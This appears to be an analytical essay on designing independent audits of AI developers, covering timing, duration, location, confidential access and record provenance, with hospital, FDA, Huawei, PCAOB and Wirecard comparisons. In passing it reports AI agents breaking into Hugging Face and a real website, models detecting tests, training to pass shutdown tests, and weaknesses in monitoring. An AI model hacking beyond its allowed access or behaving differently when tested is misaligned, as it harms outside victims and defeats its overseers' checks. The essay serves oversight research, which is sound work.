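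An audit that covers the whole period removes most of the developer's remaining benefit from advance notice. Suppose a developer usually gives safety research 5 per cent of its compute but raises this to 20 per cent for the four weeks it expects an auditor to examine. An auditor who looks only at those weeks will report 20 per cent, while one who looks at the whole year will report about 6 per cent. To get the higher figure from a full-year audit, the developer would have to give safety research 20 per cent of its compute all year.

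Surprise remains useful for checking things that leave no reliable record, such as whether anyone responds when the monitoring software raises an alarm at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Homewood and colleagues list run-throughs of a company's incident response among the tests a reviewer could carry out. If staff know the date, they will probably all be awake, and the test may not show how they would respond to an unexpected alarm.

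### How people behave while inspectors are present

An unannounced inspection is no longer a surprise once the inspectors arrive. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, tested whether this matters to patients. At 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission inspected between 2008 and 2012, they compared Medicare patients admitted during the week of an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. (Medicare is the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older Americans.) The two groups had similar characteristics and reasons for admission.

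Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). This small gap amounts to about 290 fewer deaths among the 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks. In major teaching hospitals the rate fell further, from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent. To test whether the drop was due to chance, the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times and recalculated the change in mortality each time. The actual drop was larger than 99.5 per cent of the recalculated changes.

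It isn't clear what the staff did differently. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in how long patients stayed, in the rate of one common hospital infection or in deaths from cardiac arrest. In Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017), Anupam Jena, one of the three researchers and a practising physician, called a visit "an enormous fire drill" and said the distraction could easily have made outcomes worse.

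The improvement went away after the inspectors left. An auditor who spends a week beside an AI developer's safety team may likewise see it work somewhat better than it does the rest of the year, even if nobody knew she was coming. She can correct for this by comparing what she sees with records from before she arrived.

The same problem arises with the models. Some can detect when they are being tested, as Apollo Research has warned, so a test can amount to an announced inspection even if the developer's staff don't know about it. Records of the model's ordinary work are better evidence in this respect, because that work has fewer signs of being a test.

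### Does surprise find more problems?

All the inspections in the American study were unannounced, so it can't show whether advance notice makes a difference. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds directly. The researchers invited every public hospital in Denmark to take part, and 23 (77 per cent) agreed. They randomly assigned 12 to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones, and found no difference between the groups in how well the hospitals met the performance indicators.

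This is evidence against the view that surprise is essential, and a randomised trial is the right way to test that view. But the trial was small and could have missed a modest difference. The hospitals had volunteered, and those in the unannounced group presumably knew that inspectors would come at some point. The inspectors may also have been checking things that a hospital can't improve in a few weeks, in which case notice would have made little difference. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, the protocol for an Australian study, adds that the Danish trial did not examine the effect on a hospital's safety culture. Australia has since made short-notice assessment compulsory for all its hospitals, following its own trial in 2017.

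The FDA generally inspects American drug factories without notice, but it may give foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, Mary Denigan-Macauley of GAO told lawmakers that this gives foreign factories a chance to fix problems before the inspection and makes inspectors less likely to see the factory on a normal day.

The agency has twice tried removing advance notice of inspections in India. Altaf Lal, who took over its India office in 2013, won approval that December to make every inspection there unannounced or at short notice. Chemjobber (2019) quotes an extract from a book by the journalist Katherine Eban, which describes an unannounced visit planned for a Monday in January 2014. The inspectors feared that the factory had heard about it, so they went on the Sunday instead. If a surprise visit leaks, the site can prepare as it would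 for an announced one, and the inspectors may not know.

Eban writes that the results of the programme were "instantaneous". Thakur (2026) testified to a Senate committee that the FDA nevertheless suspended it in 2015. Eban's account is a good reason to suspect that notice had been hiding problems, but it doesn't show how many more problems inspectors would have found at the same factories without notice than with it.

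The second attempt, which began in March 2022, should eventually answer that. The FDA plans about 250 unannounced and 250 announced inspections across India and China. "Unannounced" means no more than 72 hours' notice and sometimes less than one hour, while "announced" means at least eight weeks. By May 2024 the agency had started 114 inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China. GAO did not compare what the two kinds of inspection had found, and reported that the final evaluation was still several years away. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad anyway, arguing that giving foreign companies notice was a "double standard", a fairness argument that doesn't depend on whether unannounced inspections find more problems.

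Even a large difference in findings between surprise and announced inspections could have other causes. The FDA gave its most serious classification to 13 per cent of its drug inspections in 2019 and 30 per cent in 2021. That rise doesn't necessarily mean that factories got worse, because during the pandemic the agency carried out relatively more for-cause inspections, which begin with a suspicion and so tend to find more problems. Some inspectors also consistently found problems while others found none, according to GMP Compliance's *Congressional Scrutiny on FDA's Foreign Inspection Program puts Pressure on Agency*. If the most experienced inspectors made the surprise visits, or made them to the factories under most suspicion, the comparison would overstate the effect of surprise.

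Direct evidence on whether surprise changes what audits find is limited. It most strongly supports surprise audits where the audited party can hide a breach quickly and has a strong reason to, and AI developers can move chips quickly.

### What a surprise visit costs

Unannounced inspections create practical problems, some of which the FDA discovered in the first phase of its new pilot. For safety, it now sends two investigators to each unannounced inspection instead of the usual one. One factory had gone out of business. Staff at another, whose drugs were already subject to an import alert, said they weren't ready for an inspection. Investigators twice arrived to find another country's regulator already there. None of these problems was serious, and the FDA decided it did not need to redesign the pilot.

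The main difficulty with unannounced audits of an AI developer would be security. Guards at a company with valuable secrets should not admit a stranger who claims to be an auditor. The developer could solve this by vetting a named team in advance and giving its members standing passes, without being told when they will visit.

An embedded evaluator already has a pass but may still give the developer advance notice many times a day. Each time Apollo's staff go through OpenAI to speak to an employee it hasn't pre-approved, OpenAI learns that questions are coming and has time to prepare the answers.

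### How long the auditor gets

The August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that the length of a visit can matter a great deal. The three outside researchers, two of them from METR, initially had only two days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

Three people who each read a page a minute for eight hours a day would get through 8,640 pages in six days, but only 2,880 in two. Even the six-day visit was too short for the team to read everything themselves, so they relied on AI agents.

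Suppose only five documents among thousands contain evidence of a breach, and auditors can read a random 5 per cent of the total in two days. Their chance of finding at least one of the five is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. If they can read 15 per cent in six days, the chance rises to 56 per cent. Good auditors don't read at random, so they should do better than this, but they also need time to work out what a document means and to ask someone about it.

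OpenAI deserves some credit for extending the visit. But an auditor that depends on another invitation has a reason not to annoy the developer, even if, like METR, it takes no payment. It would be better for the original agreement to let the auditor extend the work by a set number of days if it explains in writing why it needs them.

Evaluators have also had little time before launches. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) proposed that before a company trains a major new model, it would state when it expects training to begin and end, who will evaluate the model, and how many weeks or months they will have. After the release, anyone could compare that statement with what happened. The proposal was meant to help carry out the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies had agreed to in Seoul in 2024.

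Such a statement would have made it clear that SecureBio had one day less than agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model. If OpenAI had announced beforehand that the examination would last five business days, outsiders would have seen the shortfall as soon as the company released the model, and could have questioned the agreed length months earlier.

Belfield acknowledges that companies may regard training dates as commercially sensitive, since competitors could use them to guess when a model will come out. One solution is to share the dates only with a government. Another would be to publish only the number of days that evaluators will have, since competitors would learn much less from that.

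Some evaluators now get far longer. Apollo's team of six will have four months at OpenAI, or about 500 working days in total. That is nearly 30 times what the Hugging Face investigators had on site, though Apollo has four broad claims to examine rather than one incident. Other evaluators have no guarantee of similar time. Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for being able to set different terms for each assessor, including how much time they get.

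### Who should choose the date?

Developers themselves think they should know in advance. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that build the most capable models. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes members as engaging outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

The best time for an audit depends on what the auditor is assessing. A reviewer of test methods is most useful early, when the developer can still change the tests. An assessor who runs her own tests needs a model close to the one customers will use, because a half-trained model may behave quite differently. Someone who reviews the full safety case has to wait until most of the evidence exists, and then needs enough time to assess it. The developer knows best when the model will reach each of these stages.

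A developer also knows when its results will look best. It can invite the assessors the week it fixes its monitoring software, or the week before it cuts its safety team. Homewood and colleagues make the same criticism of what they call ad hoc reviews, which a company commissions whenever it likes. The company might schedule them only when it expects to do well, and outsiders can't be confident there will be another.

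The Forum's argument is strongest for tests of a model, and its report explicitly excludes broader auditing practices and checks of regulatory compliance. For those, the same reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. An auditor who wants to know whether a company follows its safety policy in an ordinary week would learn less from a week the company chose than from almost any other.

Homewood and colleagues offer two alternatives to ad hoc reviews. Time-based reviews happen at regular intervals, such as once a year, so a company can't quietly skip one after a bad quarter. But staff may change their habits as the date approaches, which the paper calls "review-time behavior". Event-based reviews follow a trigger agreed in advance, such as a planned release or a major incident. Staff may also be more careful before these reviews, but extra care is desirable just before a release. If no trigger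 occurs for a long time, however, problems can grow unnoticed.

One proposal has three options, including ad hoc reviews for companies that want to do the minimum and a review every 12 months for more ambitious ones. None of the three is a surprise visit, so even under the most ambitious option, a company knows roughly when it will be reviewed and can behave better around that time.

Annual reviews may also be too infrequent. RAPS reported that a study of FDA inspections from 2012 to 2022, led by the economist Emily Cuddy, found that factories complied less well the longer it had been since their last inspection. This is only an association, but AI developers change much faster than drug factories. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's computing fleet grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, so an audit of its chips that January would have covered less than a quarter of the fleet it had by December.

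A reasonable arrangement would let the developer say when a model will be ready but not make most of the other decisions. The contract would name the events that trigger an audit, including a serious incident and the first use of a new model inside the company, and would guarantee the auditor a minimum number of working days. If the developer delivered the model late, it would have to postpone the launch so that the auditor still had those days. The auditor would check compute claims for the whole year, using logs that the developer can't rewrite. She would also make a few visits on dates she chose herself. Four visits a year would have only about a one-in-three chance of catching a breach visible on one day in ten, but the developer could never rule out a visit the next day.

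## Where should the review take place?

An auditor can work on the developer's premises, in her own office, at a secure site run by someone else, or remotely over a network connection. The most secure location tends not to be the one that best protects her independence. A developer's secrets are safest on its own premises, but there the developer also decides which computer the auditor uses, who sits beside her and what she may take home.

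The harm from a leak depends on what leaks. The worst loss would be a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training that determine how it behaves. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer can't take the copy back. Training code is less dangerous on its own, though it would help a rival build a similar model. The smallest secrets are ideas. A technique that halves the cost of training may fit on one page, and an engineer can memorize it and leave the building.

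### Four places to work

On the developer's premises, the company usually supplies the computers and can record what the auditor does on them. Nothing valuable has to leave the site, and the auditor can ask an engineer in person what a log entry means. But working on site doesn't guarantee complete evidence. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after pointing out gaps, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

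An auditor working in her own office controls the computers, and nobody from the developer can watch her work. Her office is a good place to review policies, minutes, test results and bills, but a bad place for model weights, because a small nonprofit can't defend them against a foreign intelligence service. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to show that they can handle sensitive access before they get it, and then to receive only the minimum information they need.

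Testing away from the developer can also go wrong even if nothing is stolen. OpenAI describes a hacking test by an outside firm, Irregular, in which a set-up error connected the model to the public internet. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into that site. Developers' own record is not much better, since OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face.

A government body, university or specialist company would run a neutral facility and its computers under rules that both sides had accepted. The weights are again the difficulty, because moving them there creates a second copy to defend. If several developers used the same facility, one break-in could expose all their weights. The facility could instead hold only documents and connect to the developer's servers for everything else, but the developer could then record what the auditor looked up.

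With remote access, the auditor sends requests from her own computer to a model on the developer's servers. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June. OpenAI kept the weights but gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire. Although METR worked remotely, it was bound by a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its post.

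| Site | Who controls the devices? | Who can watch the auditor? | What can leave? | What would a leak cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises | Usually the developer | The developer's staff and software | Whatever the developer allows | Mostly ideas and documents, as long as the weights stay on guarded servers |
| Auditor's office | The auditor | Nobody from the developer | Everything sent there has already left | Modest for most documents, extreme for weights |
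| Neutral facility | The operator | The operator, within agreed rules | Whatever the agreed rules allow | Extreme if several developers keep weights there |
| Remote access | The auditor at her end, the developer at the other | The developer can record every request | Model outputs and any documents the developer shares | Low for weights, higher for unreleased models' outputs |

Remote access is cheap, fairly safe, and enough for many tests of a finished model. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, outsiders may soon struggle to verify rigorous claims that an AI system will not escape its developer's control. In September, Apollo added that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it does the embedded work it recommends, but its point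 about timing is hard to dispute.

A developer could let an auditor work remotely, using the same connection that many software engineers use to read their employer's code from home. The main reasons to work on site are that conversation is easier in person and that the developer wants to keep its most sensitive material off outside networks.

### The fear of leaks to rivals

AI companies worry that evaluators who work inside them could take proprietary information to competitors. An October 2026 Reuters report carried by The Indian Express describes two remedies under discussion. Developers' employees could observe the embedded teams, and developers could bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

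The worry is reasonable because few organisations do this work, so the same ones often assess competing companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. An assessor who has just learned how one company speeds up training might find it hard to forget this while advising another, even if she doesn't intend to pass it on.

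Developers, though, already accept a similar risk from their own staff. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, where the law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a researcher can leave one for the other. Six outside assessors add little to the risk from thousands of employees, unless the assessors see far more than a typical employee does or work for several rivals at once.

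A ban on simultaneous work would deal with the second problem without doing too much harm if it applied to individuals. METR could then keep one team at Anthropic and another at OpenAI, with a rule against discussing confidential details between them. If the ban covered whole organisations, a developer could deprive its rivals of a good evaluator by hiring it first. Evaluators would also find it harder to notice that one company's safeguards were much weaker than everyone else's.

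Having employees watch the evaluators is a much worse remedy. An observer learns what the auditor suspects before the auditor has finished checking it, and can warn colleagues. The observer will also have trouble deciding what to protect. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. A new training method might be both a trade secret and the reason a model has started to deceive its users.

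### The summer pilot at OpenAI

One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research worked under close supervision at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, while testing the company's internal monitoring system. According to CNA, the two could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reported that they used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises and that OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

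OpenAI received a 61-page internal report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information from it. They could not independently disclose those redactions, so a reader of the summary cannot tell whether anything was redacted.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed public guide to a monitoring system's weak points would help anyone who wanted to evade it, possibly including future AI models that learn from public text. METR and Redwood said the pilot was not intended to give the public full transparency, and that they expected more openness in later evaluations. The terms were defensible for a security exercise whose findings were mainly for the company to act on.

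An audit of a developer's claims would suffer if the auditor had to write her notes on the developer's computer, leave them behind, and interview engineers with a colleague of theirs in the room. The developer may be able to read the notes while she is still working. Even if it never looks, an outsider can't be sure of that, so the audit appears less independent. Without her notes, she has nothing to consult when the developer disputes her draft three weeks later. An engineer may also be less frank about a failure in front of a colleague.

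Reviewers can work at OpenAI without accepting all of these terms. METR and Redwood also worked on the company's premises when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. In their published account, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

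### Protecting secrets without watching the auditor

To protect its secrets during a review on its own premises, a developer needs to control who comes in and what goes out. It doesn't need to know what the auditor is thinking, so it can leave the auditor alone to work.

Before the audit, a body that both sides trust could vet the assessors' backgrounds, finances and ties to competitors. The developer could object to a named person for a stated reason, such as a job offer from a rival, but should not be able to reject people until it gets a team it likes. Each assessor would sign a confidentiality agreement with penalties for passing on trade secrets.

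The computers should be clean devices, meaning new or freshly wiped machines that hold only software both sides have approved. The auditor could buy them, let the developer's security staff inspect them on arrival, and then seal the cases and set the passwords herself. The devices could stay on site for the whole audit, as OpenAI's did, without the developer being able to read their contents.

Even with her own computer, the auditor may reveal what she is investigating through the files she requests. The developer could prevent this by copying the whole code library and its documentation onto her machine at the start, so that the server's logs show only one large transfer and not which files she read. The training data is far too big to copy in full, but she could request large random batches and hide the records she wants among them.

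The auditor also needs to keep her notes. She can encrypt them, which makes them unreadable without a key that only she has, and store a copy outside the developer's control. The developer may fear that she will smuggle out the model's weights in the same file, but a daily limit on file size largely prevents this. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each. With a limit of 10 megabytes a day, the auditor could take out more than 3,000 pages of plain text daily, but smuggling out the weights would take 100,000 days, or about 270 years.

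A size limit does not protect an idea that fits on one page. If the developer insists on checking the notes for such ideas, a vetted outsider who works for neither side could do it and block only items on a list agreed in advance. This is somewhat slower, and the parties may argue about the list, but the developer never reads unfinished criticism of itself.

Finally, the auditor needs a private room where she can talk to her team and interview employees. A guard can escort her to the door and through any server hall, but the room itself should have no company observer, microphone or camera. The developer would have to trust that she wasn't memorising its secrets, though an observer couldn't prevent that either.

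### The Huawei centre

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened its Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010 under an agreement with the British government. For a decade, the centre looked for security flaws in equipment that Huawei sold to British phone networks. Huawei owned the building, paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held high-level British security clearances and could examine the company's source code.

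In 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that the UK centre assessing Huawei's products was staffed by Huawei's own employees. A government review that year decided to keep the staff on Huawei's payroll, partly because they might lose full access to the code and the engineers if they worked for someone else. The review gave GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, a leading role in senior appointments and recommended an oversight board. The board began work in 2014, chaired by a senior GCHQ official and with Huawei executives among its members. Each year it commissioned the accounting firm Ernst & Young to audit whether the centre operated independently of Huawei's headquarters.

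These arrangements seem to have worked better than critics feared. The yearly audits found no major concerns about the centre's independence, and Huawei's funding didn't lead to favourable reports. In 2018 the centre told British operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems. The following year the oversight board said publicly that it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks from Huawei's equipment.

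The centre had more trouble showing that it was examining the right code. Huawei's process for converting source code into the programs that run on machines was so inconsistent that the centre could not generally confirm that the code it had inspected matched the programs in British networks. The centre also couldn't make Huawei improve, and the board reported in 2019 that the company had made no material progress on the problems raised the year before.

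An AI auditor could face the same mismatch if she examined one version of a model while customers used another. The remedy is easier here because a model's weights are a fixed set of numbers. The auditor can calculate a cryptographic hash of the weights and compare it with the hash of the weights on the servers customers use. She would have to repeat the check after every update and separately compare the instructions and filters around the model.

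In July 2020 the government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that new American sanctions would cut Huawei off from the chips and design tools it had been using, which the centre could not have discovered in the source code.

### The Hong Kong inspections

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American regulator of audit firms, faced a different problem. It inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, wherever those firms are. But for more than a decade, China refused to give it full access to firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing national security and sovereignty. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in Chinese companies' shares if the PCAOB could not inspect their auditors for three years in a row.

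China signed an agreement in August 2022. The PCAOB's conditions were that it alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors would see complete working papers with nothing blacked out and could keep the information they needed, except for certain items, such as personal data, which they could view but not keep. They could also interview anyone involved in the audits.

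More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. The PCAOB announced in December that it had obtained complete access for the first time. Its reports, published in May 2023, found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, meaning that the firms had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. Inspectors who had accepted only selected papers might well have missed some of these deficiencies.

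Hong Kong was convenient but not really neutral, since it is part of China. By the Chinese securities regulator's account of the agreement, the Americans would obtain papers through the Chinese authorities and conduct interviews with Chinese participation, so it is uncertain how private the interviews were. The eight audits were also a small sample, chosen to test access as well as quality, so they can't show how common bad audits were among Chinese firms generally.

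The view-only rule is worth adopting for AI audits. An auditor could read all of a sensitive training method on a screen in a locked room without taking a copy, provided she could keep notes on what was wrong with it. The threat behind the agreement would be much harder to reproduce. The PCAOB could declare that China had obstructed its work, and Chinese companies could then lose access to American investors. An AI evaluator who works by invitation can complain or leave, but cannot impose a comparable penalty.

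### What a visit to a data centre can show

A review of a compute claim may need to take place away from the developer's office, because the chips are in data centres, often in other states or countries. An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips, compare their serial numbers with purchase records, and switch on a random selection of servers to see whether they work. If 5 per cent of the servers in a hall are dummies and she tests 60 at random, she has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

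The chip count limits how much computing the site could have done. For example, ten thousand H100 chips could do at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days, even at peak speed. If the developer says that its safety team did more than that on those chips in that time, the claim is false even if the logs support it.

The wiring shows what kinds of work the chips can do together. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results over a fast network. An inspector can trace the cables to see how many chips share such a network. Chips without one can still run models that answer customers' questions, but they would be poorly suited to training a large model. Engineers can change the cables after the inspector leaves, so she may need to seal some connections or come back.

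Power use provides another check on the chip count. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers need about 13 megawatts, plus cooling. If the developer has declared 10,000 chips and the electricity meter regularly shows 30 megawatts, the inspector should ask what else is in the building. A low reading is less suspicious, since many chips may just have been idle that day.

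None of this reveals what the chips computed. Workload classification can narrow the possibilities, but the inspector still needs access to the logs, the code and the people who ran the jobs. A visit also can't show that the developer has no chips elsewhere.

An auditor also needs permission to enter the data center. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so they can't grant it on their own. The owner may have other customers' machines in the same building and its own reasons to keep outsiders away from them. A developer that promises inspections would therefore need to write the auditor's right of entry into its contracts with the cloud companies, preferably before it rents the chips.

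## Which records and people must the auditor be able to reach?

An honest, skilled auditor with plenty of time can still reach the conclusion the developer wants if the developer chooses the evidence. Suppose a developer carried out 200 training runs last year and its models learned to cheat in 20 of them. It gives the auditor the records of 50 runs, none of which show cheating. If she treats these as a random sample, she will report that the true rate is probably below 6 per cent (3 ÷ 50), when it is 10 per cent. If she had picked 50 of the 200 runs at random, the chance of including at least one with cheating would have been over 99 per cent.

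When a developer chooses which records an auditor sees, the audit can lose its independence as well as its accuracy. The developer can determine the result through its selection, even if the auditor judges every record for herself. An outsider who knows this has good reason to discount a favourable report, even if it is correct. Partial access can also affect the auditor's judgement directly if she needs the developer's goodwill to get more records.

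Some limits on access are harmless. An auditor of compute claims has no use for employees' medical records, for example. A developer that refuses a request on security grounds may be sincere, but unless the auditor sees the material, she can't tell whether security is the real reason or a convenient excuse.

### Breadth, depth, control and provenance

Breadth is the range of models, systems and teams that the auditor may examine. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. An auditor who may examine only the model can't find out whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it runs AI agents.

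Depth is how far into each system the auditor can look. With the shallowest access, she sees only a model's answers. With deeper access, she can read its written reasoning, the scores it received in training, the code, the logs and the weights. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* includes an example of why this matters from John Steidley, chief of staff at the research group Palisade Research. Suppose a model passes a test of whether it resists being shut down. A model trained to do well on that test gives the same answers as one that accepts shutdown, so only someone with the training data and test logs can establish whether the developer trained the model for the test.

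The auditor needs the power to pick the sample, because deep access to 50 training runs that the developer selected may be less useful than a quick look at 50 that she drew at random. The list she draws from also has to be complete, since random sampling won't find a run that the developer left off it. She can check the list against bills or log-in records, which other departments keep for other reasons. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own measures and criteria, since a company that chooses the test can influence the result about as much as one that chooses the sample.

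A record's provenance is where it came from and who could have changed it before it reached the auditor. Provenance is easy to neglect because a forged document can look exactly like a real one.

### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported that it held large sums in Asian bank accounts that a trustee managed. Its auditor, EY, approved its financial statements for about a decade. In June 2020 the Financial Times reported that for three years EY had not asked OCBC, a bank in Singapore, to confirm directly that it held up to €1 billion of Wirecard's money. EY had instead relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

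By then Wirecard claimed €1.9 billion was in two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents showing the accounts were forgeries. Wirecard admitted that the money probably didn't exist and filed for insolvency that week.

There clearly was a fraud at Wirecard, and EY said it was the victim of an elaborate scheme involving several parties around the world. But the standard defence against forged bank statements is for the auditor to write to the bank herself and have it reply directly to her, so the client never handles the reply. In 2023 the German audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties in the Wirecard audits.

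EY could have studied ten times as many screenshots without learning that the money was missing, but one genuine reply from the bank would have alerted it. Wirecard said in 2020 that someone had also sent its auditor false confirmations in the name of the trustee or its banks. An auditor therefore needs to find the bank's address herself rather than get it from the client.

### Records that would test a compute claim

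When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can confirm the developer's usage to the auditor, much as a bank confirms account balances in a financial audit. The developer signs a letter authorising the provider to answer the auditor's questions. The auditor then writes to the provider, at an address she has found independently, and asks for the year's bills, the number and type of chips the developer reserved, and the power readings for those machines. A spreadsheet of the same figures from the developer might be accurate, but she couldn't tell from it whether someone had deleted a row.

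Suppose the claim is that a developer used 180 million chip-hours on safety research last year. The auditor would want these records:

| Record | Best source | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and bills | Cloud provider | Many hours on the bills that appear in no internal log |
| Scheduler log | Provider if it runs the scheduler, otherwise the developer | Fewer than 180 million hours under safety projects |
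| Power readings | Provider or data-centre owner | Chips that sat idle for much of the time |
| Code and results from a random sample of jobs | Developer | Jobs labelled "safety" that had another purpose |
| Staff requests for chips, and the replies | Developer | Repeated refusals to safety teams |

The scheduler, the program that assigns computing jobs to chips, logs who ran each job, on which chips and for how long. Developers often run the scheduler themselves on rented machines, so even the best log may come from the party under audit. That makes tamper-evident logs and the comparison with bills more important.

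Requests for chips are useful evidence because they date from before anyone thought about the audit. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly asked for chips repeatedly and didn't get them. If those requests were in writing, an auditor could learn more from them than from any later summary of the compute the team received.

Power readings can expose a false claim about compute use that the bills appear to support. Suppose a developer reserved 2,000 H100 chips in 250 servers for a safety team all year and says the team used them fully. At 10 kilowatts per server, they would have consumed about 21,900 megawatt-hours, but the provider's meters show 9,000. If an idle server draws 2 kilowatts, the servers would have consumed 4,380 megawatt-hours even if no one had used them. That leaves 4,620 for actual work, compared with 17,520 at full use, so the team used the chips for only about a quarter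 of the time they were reserved.

Cloud providers are less independent of AI developers than an ordinary bank is of its customers. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. A provider that has invested in a developer has some reason to help it look good, though falsifying bills would put the provider's own accounts at risk. Where a company owns its chips, as Google does, the auditor could check the compute total with the firms that supplied the hardware and electricity.

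### Records that would test a safety claim

A developer holds most of the evidence about its own safety, so an auditor can seldom go to an outside source. She can still avoid relying on the people who made the claim. Suppose a developer says that its software monitors every AI agent in the company, that staff investigate every alarm, and that an executive read the test results before approving the latest release. The records to ask for are:

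| Record | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| List of all running agents, taken from billing or log-in systems | Agents that the monitoring team doesn't know about |
| Every alarm, including those that staff dismissed | Serious alarms that nobody followed up |
| Random transcripts of agents' work | Misbehaviour that raised no alarm |
| All test results, including abandoned tests | Bad results that staff left out of the summary |
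| Dated emails, minutes and approvals | Approval that came before the results |

For a claim about how training shaped a model, she would add the kind of training records that Apollo is to inspect at OpenAI.

The auditor should run the searches herself where she can. Access to the alarm database, for example, lets her decide which alarms are serious, instead of asking the monitoring team for "all serious alarms" and relying on a team member's definition.

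Outsiders hold some evidence about incidents. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised access connected with its systems, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), though OpenAI said a notification doesn't always mean anyone reached confidential information. An auditor could write to a random sample of those organisations and compare their server logs with OpenAI's account of what its agents did. For a safety claim, this would be the closest equivalent to a financial auditor confirming a balance directly with the client's bank. It wouldn't find victims that OpenAI had failed to notify, although some of them may have noticed the intrusion themselves.

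### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much access to records and people an auditor needs depends on how much she is willing to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell what kind of confidence an audit supports.

| Level | Access and method | What readers may conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | An audit of one system over a limited period, relying heavily on information from the company | That system has certain properties, provided the company's information is sound | Yes, it is the best current practice |
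| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at the organisation | Something about risks across the company as well as in one system | A near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | All relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Much more about the whole company, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet |
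| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that can withstand deception | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet |

The evidence should include model internals, training processes, the allocation of compute, governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to the level of the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a small part of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI systems might also analyse records that are too sensitive to share, and help with the volume of records. The auditor would need to check the software's work and make sure the developer hadn't written its instructions.

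EY's audits of Wirecard would have fallen far short of AAL-4, but that doesn't mean that every AI audit needs to reach that level. Selective disclosure is probably a more common danger than forgery. Forging a year of training logs would take many engineers, any of whom might talk, while one person can leave out an awkward file and may not even feel dishonest. AAL-2 would already give considerable protection against selective disclosure. The levels are most useful as warnings to readers, since anyone who sees "AAL-1" on a favourable report knows that its conclusions assume the company told the truth.

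### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It promised them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in ITPro), including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The terms differ a good deal between the four organisations.

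| Assessor | Subject | Models and records | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Selected released and unreleased models, saved training versions, relevant code and data, reward records, flagged behaviour | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
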